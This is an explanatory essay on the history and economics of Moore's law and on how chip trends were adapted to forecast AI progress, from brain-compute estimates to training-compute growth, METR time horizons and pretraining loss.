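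The rate of the late 1990s matches the 18-month doubling of performance that people credit to David House. Performance growth on mathematical programs slowed less, from 64% a year to 25%. These tests leave most cores unused, so they understate the gain for work that is easily split among cores. On a version of the tests that runs several copies of the programs at once, growth averaged 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, still about half the rate of the 1990s.

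### Cost per transistor

Cost per transistor is the product of two quantities:

(processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × (silicon area ÷ number of transistors).

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a unit of wafer area multiplied by the area the transistor takes up. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, called a node, was supposed to halve the area per transistor. The cost per unit of area stayed nearly constant for decades, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, which are cheaper to process for their size. The cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year if it halves every three years, and by 29% a year if it halves every two.

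Chipmakers last changed wafer size around 2002, when they moved to 300 millimeters. Intel had expected 450-millimeter wafers by its 22-nanometer node, but the industry never adopted them. Flamm took the figures below from a chart that Intel showed its investors in 2015, with each quantity set to 1 in 2002.

| Year and node | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
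| 2002, 130 nanometers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2008, 45 nanometers | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2012, 22 nanometers | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014, 14 nanometers | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Over the twelve years, processing a given area of silicon became 2.5 times as expensive, but transistors shrank so much that the cost of each fell to a ninth. The decline averaged about 17% a year, slower than the old trend but still substantial.

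The figures are hard to trust, though. In 2012 Intel showed investors that the cost of a transistor had fallen by 89% between the 90-nanometer and 22-nanometer nodes, but in its 2015 figures the drop was only 74%. The 2012 chart also shows cost declines slowing after 2007, while the 2015 chart shows them speeding up at the end. Flamm suspects that Intel switched from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical density that ignores the space taken up by wiring.

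Then Intel's schedule slipped. It had introduced its 14-nanometer node in 2014 and expected its 10-nanometer node about three years later, but the 10-nanometer chips reached volume production only in late 2019. Even if the new node cut the cost of a transistor by the 41% Intel had projected, the saving over five years was less than 10% a year.

Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which paid other companies to make their chips, had already said around 2012 to 2015 that their costs per transistor had stopped falling or were falling more slowly. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometer node and waited five years, until 2016, to move their graphics chips from 28 nanometers to the 14- and 16-nanometer nodes. A Samsung executive said the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometers.

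Intel and its rivals could both have been telling the truth. Chips are printed using a set of masks, stencils that carry the circuit pattern. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometers and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14. The newer set adds $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer if the manufacturer makes 5,000 wafers, but $20,000 to $36,000 if it makes only 500. That is far more than the $6,000 to $10,000 that Flamm estimates for processing the wafer itself. Intel could easily afford the masks because it sold several hundred million processors a year, but for a chip with modest sales, an older node became cheaper.

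### The dispute over prices

Memory chip prices are a good test of whether transistors stopped getting cheaper, because the chips are standardized. By the Bank of Korea's export index, DRAM prices fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose 2% a year until 2016. The decline in flash memory prices slowed from 27% a year to 13%. Slower technical progress may not be the whole reason, since by 2011 three firms made at least 80% of the world's DRAM and had less need to cut prices.

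Processor prices are harder to measure because each new model differs from the last. The official US index for processors, which follows the price of each model over time, showed hardly any decline after 2010. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that this method stopped working because Intel no longer routinely cut the price of an old chip when a better one came out. Intel cut the price of every model launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about a fifth of those launched after 2009.

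If Intel keeps an old chip at $300 and launches one that is 40% faster at the same price, the official price index records no change, although a buyer of the new chip pays 29% less for the same performance. Byrne and colleagues therefore compared newly launched chips by price and SPEC score. They found that prices adjusted for performance fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell 6% a year.

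Flamm replies that a test score alone is not enough, because features such as the number of cores affect a chip's manufacturing cost as well as its speed, and leaving them out can distort the result. In a hypothetical market he constructed, quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, but a calculation that used only speed gave a fall of $75. He also cites a study by Sawyer and So, who reproduced the fast decline and found that it shrank dramatically once they added the chips' features. Flamm's own index, which uses many features, fell only 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2014.

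Byrne and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that a list of features that includes clock speed misses improvements Intel made in other ways after clock speeds stalled. In their raw figures, list prices of new chips fell by 11% a year while performance rose by up to 29%, so a rough estimate is that the price per unit of performance fell by up to about 31% a year (0.89/1.29 = 0.69). Using Flamm's 17% growth for single tasks instead gives a fall of 24%. The sample leans towards expensive chips, but a near-standstill seems too pessimistic as a measure of what buyers of new chips got for their money.

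Neither index shows conclusively what happened to the cost of making a transistor. Intel set out to raise its profit margins after 2010, when AMD was a weak competitor, so its prices could have diverged from its costs.

### Chips in 2026

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, expected to begin mass production of its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2025). It planned to follow with A16 in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that A16 has slipped to 2027, which TSMC attributes to its customers' timing. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reports that the next full generation, A14, is due for trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. No part of the transistor measures the 2, 1.6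 or 1.4 nanometers that these names suggest.

TSMC is targeting nearly 20% more density for A14 than for N2, with either 10 to 15% more speed at the same power or 25 to 30% less power at the same speed (TrendForce, 2026). At 20% every two and a half to three years, density would double about every ten years. Under Dennard scaling, one generation would have doubled the density and raised the speed by 40%, with no increase in power per area. A14 would produce about 20% more heat per square millimeter than N2 if designers used the extra speed, or 10 to 16% less if they kept the old speed.

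The design kit for A14 was ready by November 2026. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports that "boost cells" are expected to give 14% more speed or 23% less power than N2P, an improved N2. A16 offers a smaller density gain, which PhoneArena's *TSMC's A16 process node will be ready for mass production later this year* puts at 10% at most over N2P. A16's main novelty is delivering power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

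Other chipmakers' new processes also fall well short of doubling density. Intel says its 18A process, which went into production in 2025 with back-side power, is 30% denser than the one before it. Samsung announced a 5% reduction in area for its first 2-nanometer process.

With such small gains in density, even a moderate rise in wafer prices makes transistors more expensive. N2 wafers reportedly cost about $30,000, so A14 would lower the price of a transistor only if its wafers sold for less than about $36,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*, a rumored price of $45,000 probably refers to A16. If that is right, and A16 is 10% denser than N2, each transistor will cost buyers 36% more (1.5/1.1 = 1.36).

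These are prices rather than manufacturing costs, and demand for AI chips has made capacity scarce. TrendForce (2025) reported forecasts that TSMC would charge 3 to 10% more for its advanced processes in 2026. For a customer who stays on the same process, such an increase directly raises the price of each transistor.

Better printing could speed up the shrinking. The finest detail a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics collect. The newest machines, from the Dutch company ASML, raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which allows details 40% smaller. ASML shipped the first one to Intel at the end of 2023, but TSMC said in 2025 that it would make A14 without them. The new machines are very expensive and expose only half as large an area at a time as the previous ones.

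The area a lithography machine can expose at once also limits the size of a chip. Earlier machines expose at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, and the largest AI chips are already close to that limit. Increases in chip size have therefore almost stopped adding components, although Moore expected in 1975 that they would continue to do so.

Manufacturers get around the limit by joining several chips in one package. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one chip, and its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two. The second chip accounts for a factor of 2 in this 2.6-fold increase, and the extra transistors on each chip account for a factor of only 1.3. Splitting a design into smaller chips also improves the yield. If 60% of large chips work, about 77% (the square root of 0.6) of chips half that size will, and the manufacturer can discard the bad ones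 before joining the rest.

Whether this continues Moore's law depends on whether one counts transistors per chip or per package. In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead on grounds of cost while defending the prices of new graphics cards. He said wafers had become much more expensive and buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money. Huang had an interest in saying so, but wafer prices support his claim.

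Days later Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said the law was alive and set a goal of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. In 2017 Intel had defended the law with figures for cost per transistor, which it then stopped publishing. By 2022 it was instead using the number of components per package.

The IRDS, the successor to the industry's old roadmap, also expects continued progress, but in transistor density. Its recent editions project that printed dimensions will reach their limit around the end of the decade, after which manufacturers would add transistors by stacking them in layers. They have built flash memory this way for years, which works because few of its cells are active at once. Processors are harder to stack because two active layers send twice the heat through the same surface, the problem Keyes described in 1969.

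## How did Moore's law become a model for forecasting AI, and does the model hold?

People who wanted to predict when machine intelligence would arrive started with chips, which had the longest and steadiest exponential trend in technology. They extended that trend to estimate when computer hardware would match a brain. Later forecasters plotted trends in the computing used to train AI models, and then in what the models could do.

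### Computers as powerful as brains

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a clear version of the argument in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to match the retina at detecting edges and motion. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec extrapolated the decline in computing prices and concluded that affordable machines of this power would appear in the 2020s.

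The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power differently in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He also extended the trend back through vacuum tubes and relays to the mechanical calculators of about 1900, and argued that another technology would take over when chips stopped improving.

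Both forecasts have the same form:

date = today + doubling time × log2(power of a brain ÷ power the money buys today).

Because of the logarithm, a poor estimate of the brain's computing power has a limited effect on the forecast date. Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, but that adds only 7.6 doublings, or about eight years at the yearly doubling Kurzweil expected. An error in the doubling time matters more. If computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same 7.6 doublings take 19 years.

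Moravec's date for the hardware held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in 2022 at $1,599, does about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at standard precision and about four times as many at a lower precision common in AI. Kurzweil's date was too early, since $1,000 at that price bought between a four-hundredth and a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast.

An implicit assumption of these forecasts is that enough computing power will produce humanlike ability. A graphics card that matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing capacity does nothing humanlike without a suitable program. In practice, such programs have come from training, which takes far more computation than running the trained program. Kurzweil did allow time for software development, and predicted machines of human-level intelligence in 2029.

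Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, dealt with this problem in a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by instead estimating how much computing it would take to train transformative AI. She defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest anchor, 10^24 calculations, was the computing a human brain does while growing up, at 10^15 calculations per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years). Her highest, about 10^41, was all the computing that nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She weighted several such estimates, extended trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

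Cotra's report made the premise explicit, but its range of uncertainty spanned seventeen powers of ten. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, twenty times the report's lowest anchor. GPT-4 was not transformative in Cotra's sense, though she had given that anchor little weight. More training did make models steadily better, so a weaker form of the premise has held, but it can't be used to predict how much computing a particular ability requires.

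### The growth of training compute

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given about a sevenfold increase over the same period.

Growth in training compute soon slowed. GPT-4 came 65 months after AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program at the top of their chart. At the 2018 rate, compute would have doubled 19 times in that period, rising more than another 500,000-fold, but it rose roughly a hundredfold. Moore's first rate lasted ten years before he halved it. The 2018 rate failed sooner because much of the early growth came from researchers moving from a few chips to thousands, which they could do only once.

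With a longer record, Epoch AI found in 2024 that training compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, which means doubling every five or six months. Its other measurements allow a rough split of a 4.5-fold yearly increase:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.35 | 0.4 |
| Longer training runs | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| More chips and everything else | 2.8 | 1.5 |
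| All together | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The third factor is a remainder, like Moore's "cleverness" in 1975, and includes lower-precision arithmetic and better use of each chip. But most of it is spending. Faster chips, the part closest to Moore's law, account for only about a fifth of the doublings. They have kept improving partly because AI training divides easily among many processors, so the end of Dennard scaling affected it less than ordinary programs. Computing per dollar grew more slowly than training compute, doubling about every two and a half years across graphics chips released from 2006 to 2021, according to Epoch AI.

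Training time is closest to its limit. Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that a run longer than about 15 months makes no sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would finish with a better model. A run of three or four months can therefore become only about four times as long, which equals about one year of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

Running out of money would matter much more. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of leading training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading run cost $100 million in 2023, one would cost more than $600 billion in 2033. Companies could pay that only if AI earned enormous revenue, much as chipmakers could pay for ever more research only while their market grew.

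### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a direct measure of what a model can do, which neither hardware nor training compute provides. Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The measure, called a model's time horizon, is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete 50% of the time.

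To find it, they fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Real results are lumpier. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, although its horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

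In March 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The website AI Digest called this trend "a new Moore's law for AI agents". An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so the level at which the curve flattened would have been nearly arbitrary.

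Progress soon outpaced the seven-month doubling trend. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At the old rate, horizons would have grown from 50 minutes to about six hours in twenty months, less than a sixth of a 40-hour week.

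Even forecasters who allowed for some acceleration underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who had since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. A time horizon of one work week in November would fall between her two forecasts.

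These long horizons are much less certain than the early ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

### What the horizon measures

Moore counted chip components, which are all the same kind of thing, but an hour of human work is a less regular unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

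Leading models passed through that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the scale. The later rise from 50 minutes to a work week needs another explanation, because it lies beyond that stretch, where Fithian found the relation close to regular.

Errors in measuring how long people take on tasks affect the trend less than the horizons. If every human time is double the true value, every horizon doubles too, but the slope of the line on a logarithmic plot stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that a plausible systematic error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The slope could still be biased if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks.

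A harder objection is that most paid work is messier than METR's original tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. People also attempt them without knowing the project, like a new hire. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). For matched models, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold.

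Part of the gap may come from converting benchmark scores into hours. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time. However, Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than projected. Four months is a short record, but if the difference lasts, METR's doubling time does not apply to everyday work.

METR's November tests point to the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to train them this way to choose a research direction.

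Cotra raises a different problem, that the horizon could understate the length of projects models can do. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a team can split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If models can do each piece and manage how the work is divided, they could take on projects far longer than their horizon. She thinks this probably won't work fully, but it might work for many software projects.

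### Predicting from a short record

A curve's past growth may not be a good guide to its future, whatever the curve measures. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) with cost data for 62 technologies. They applied six forecasting rules to only the data available at earlier dates, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

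The best rule was Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was a close second. The two are hard to tell apart because they are equivalent when total production grows exponentially. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is total production, and x grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is a fixed percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law has only a slight advantage, and that when one rule overpredicts, the other usually does too.

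Moore's law and Wright's law lead to different forecasts when production growth changes. If AI companies stopped increasing their spending, a forecaster using Moore's law would expect the old pace to continue, while one using Wright's law would expect a slowdown. Most growth in training compute comes from spending, so Wright's law is safer for forecasting it.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to work out how large forecast errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. In the simplest case the shocks are independent, with variance σ².

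A forecast t years ahead then has two sources of error. The t future shocks add tσ². The forecaster must also estimate the drift by averaging m past yearly changes, which leaves an error of variance σ²/m in the yearly rate. Over t years that error grows t-fold, and its variance t²-fold. So

expected squared error = σ² × (t + t²/m).

For a ten-year forecast, five past changes give 10 + 100/5 = 30, and fifty give 10 + 100/50 = 12. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about 1.6 times as large with five past changes as with fifty. If σ is 0.2, meaning typical shocks of about 20% a year, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of three with five past changes and a factor of two with fifty.

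Ten times as much data therefore helps less than one might expect, because 10 of the 12 units of error come from shocks that have not happened yet. A forecaster with only five observations also has a poor estimate of σ. When errors are measured against the forecaster's own estimate of σ, the average squared error doubles to 60 for the short record but rises only to about 12.5 for the long one. Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets shocks carry over from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger.

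METR's data begin in 2019, so they cover only about seven yearly changes, compared with more than sixty years of data on chips. Moore had only five data points in 1965, and his forecast did well. The formula allows for that kind of luck, but it assumes that the underlying rate never changes, and in AI it already has. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

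### A trend that bent upwards

A sharper break appeared in November 2026, in pretraining loss. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training for most of AI's recent history, teaches a model to predict the next piece of a text, before it learns to act as an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A probability of 50% scores 0.69 and one of 90% scores 0.11, so lower is better.

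In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on unseen text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than the 0.07 it fell in the preceding three years.

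Someone extending the old trend line in January would have missed this. The usual scaling laws didn't predict it either. They imply that each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the curve should have flattened as computing grew steadily.

AI may be speeding up its own development. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI made progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, but the models here are OpenAI's. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow period was the anomaly, and the faster progress since then is partly catching up, which cannot last. Thirteen models from one company are too few to decide between the two explanations.

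The break could also be partly an artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that the sample of unseen code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces after GPT-4, which can shift the scores.

Loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, yet over part of that time METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose from about five minutes to 110 minutes, reached by the reasoning model o3. The gains came mainly from later stages of training. Anyone who treated loss as AI's Moore's law would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, just as clock speeds after 2005 were a poor guide to transistor counts.

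### Do AI companies have a roadmap?

Moore's law lasted partly because companies planned around it. To some extent, suppliers now plan around AI companies' data center projects in the same way. When OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they intended to spend $500 billion on the Stargate data centers over four years, chipmakers and power companies learned how much demand to prepare for.

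The organizers of the chip roadmaps could list the inventions still needed to reach their targets. AI companies have plans to buy computing, but none can list the inventions needed to get from a work-week horizon to a one-year horizon, or promise suppliers that a given number of chips will be enough. Their plans can keep training compute growing as long as investors pay, but they don't determine how fast ability grows.

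Pachocki has proposed a shared schedule with nearly the opposite purpose from the chip industry's roadmaps. It would let AI companies slow down together, which chipmakers never managed to do. Under the proposal, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

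Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes a shared measure but points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company held to a limit on loss could work on reinforcement learning instead, and use the wait to look for better ways to train the next model.
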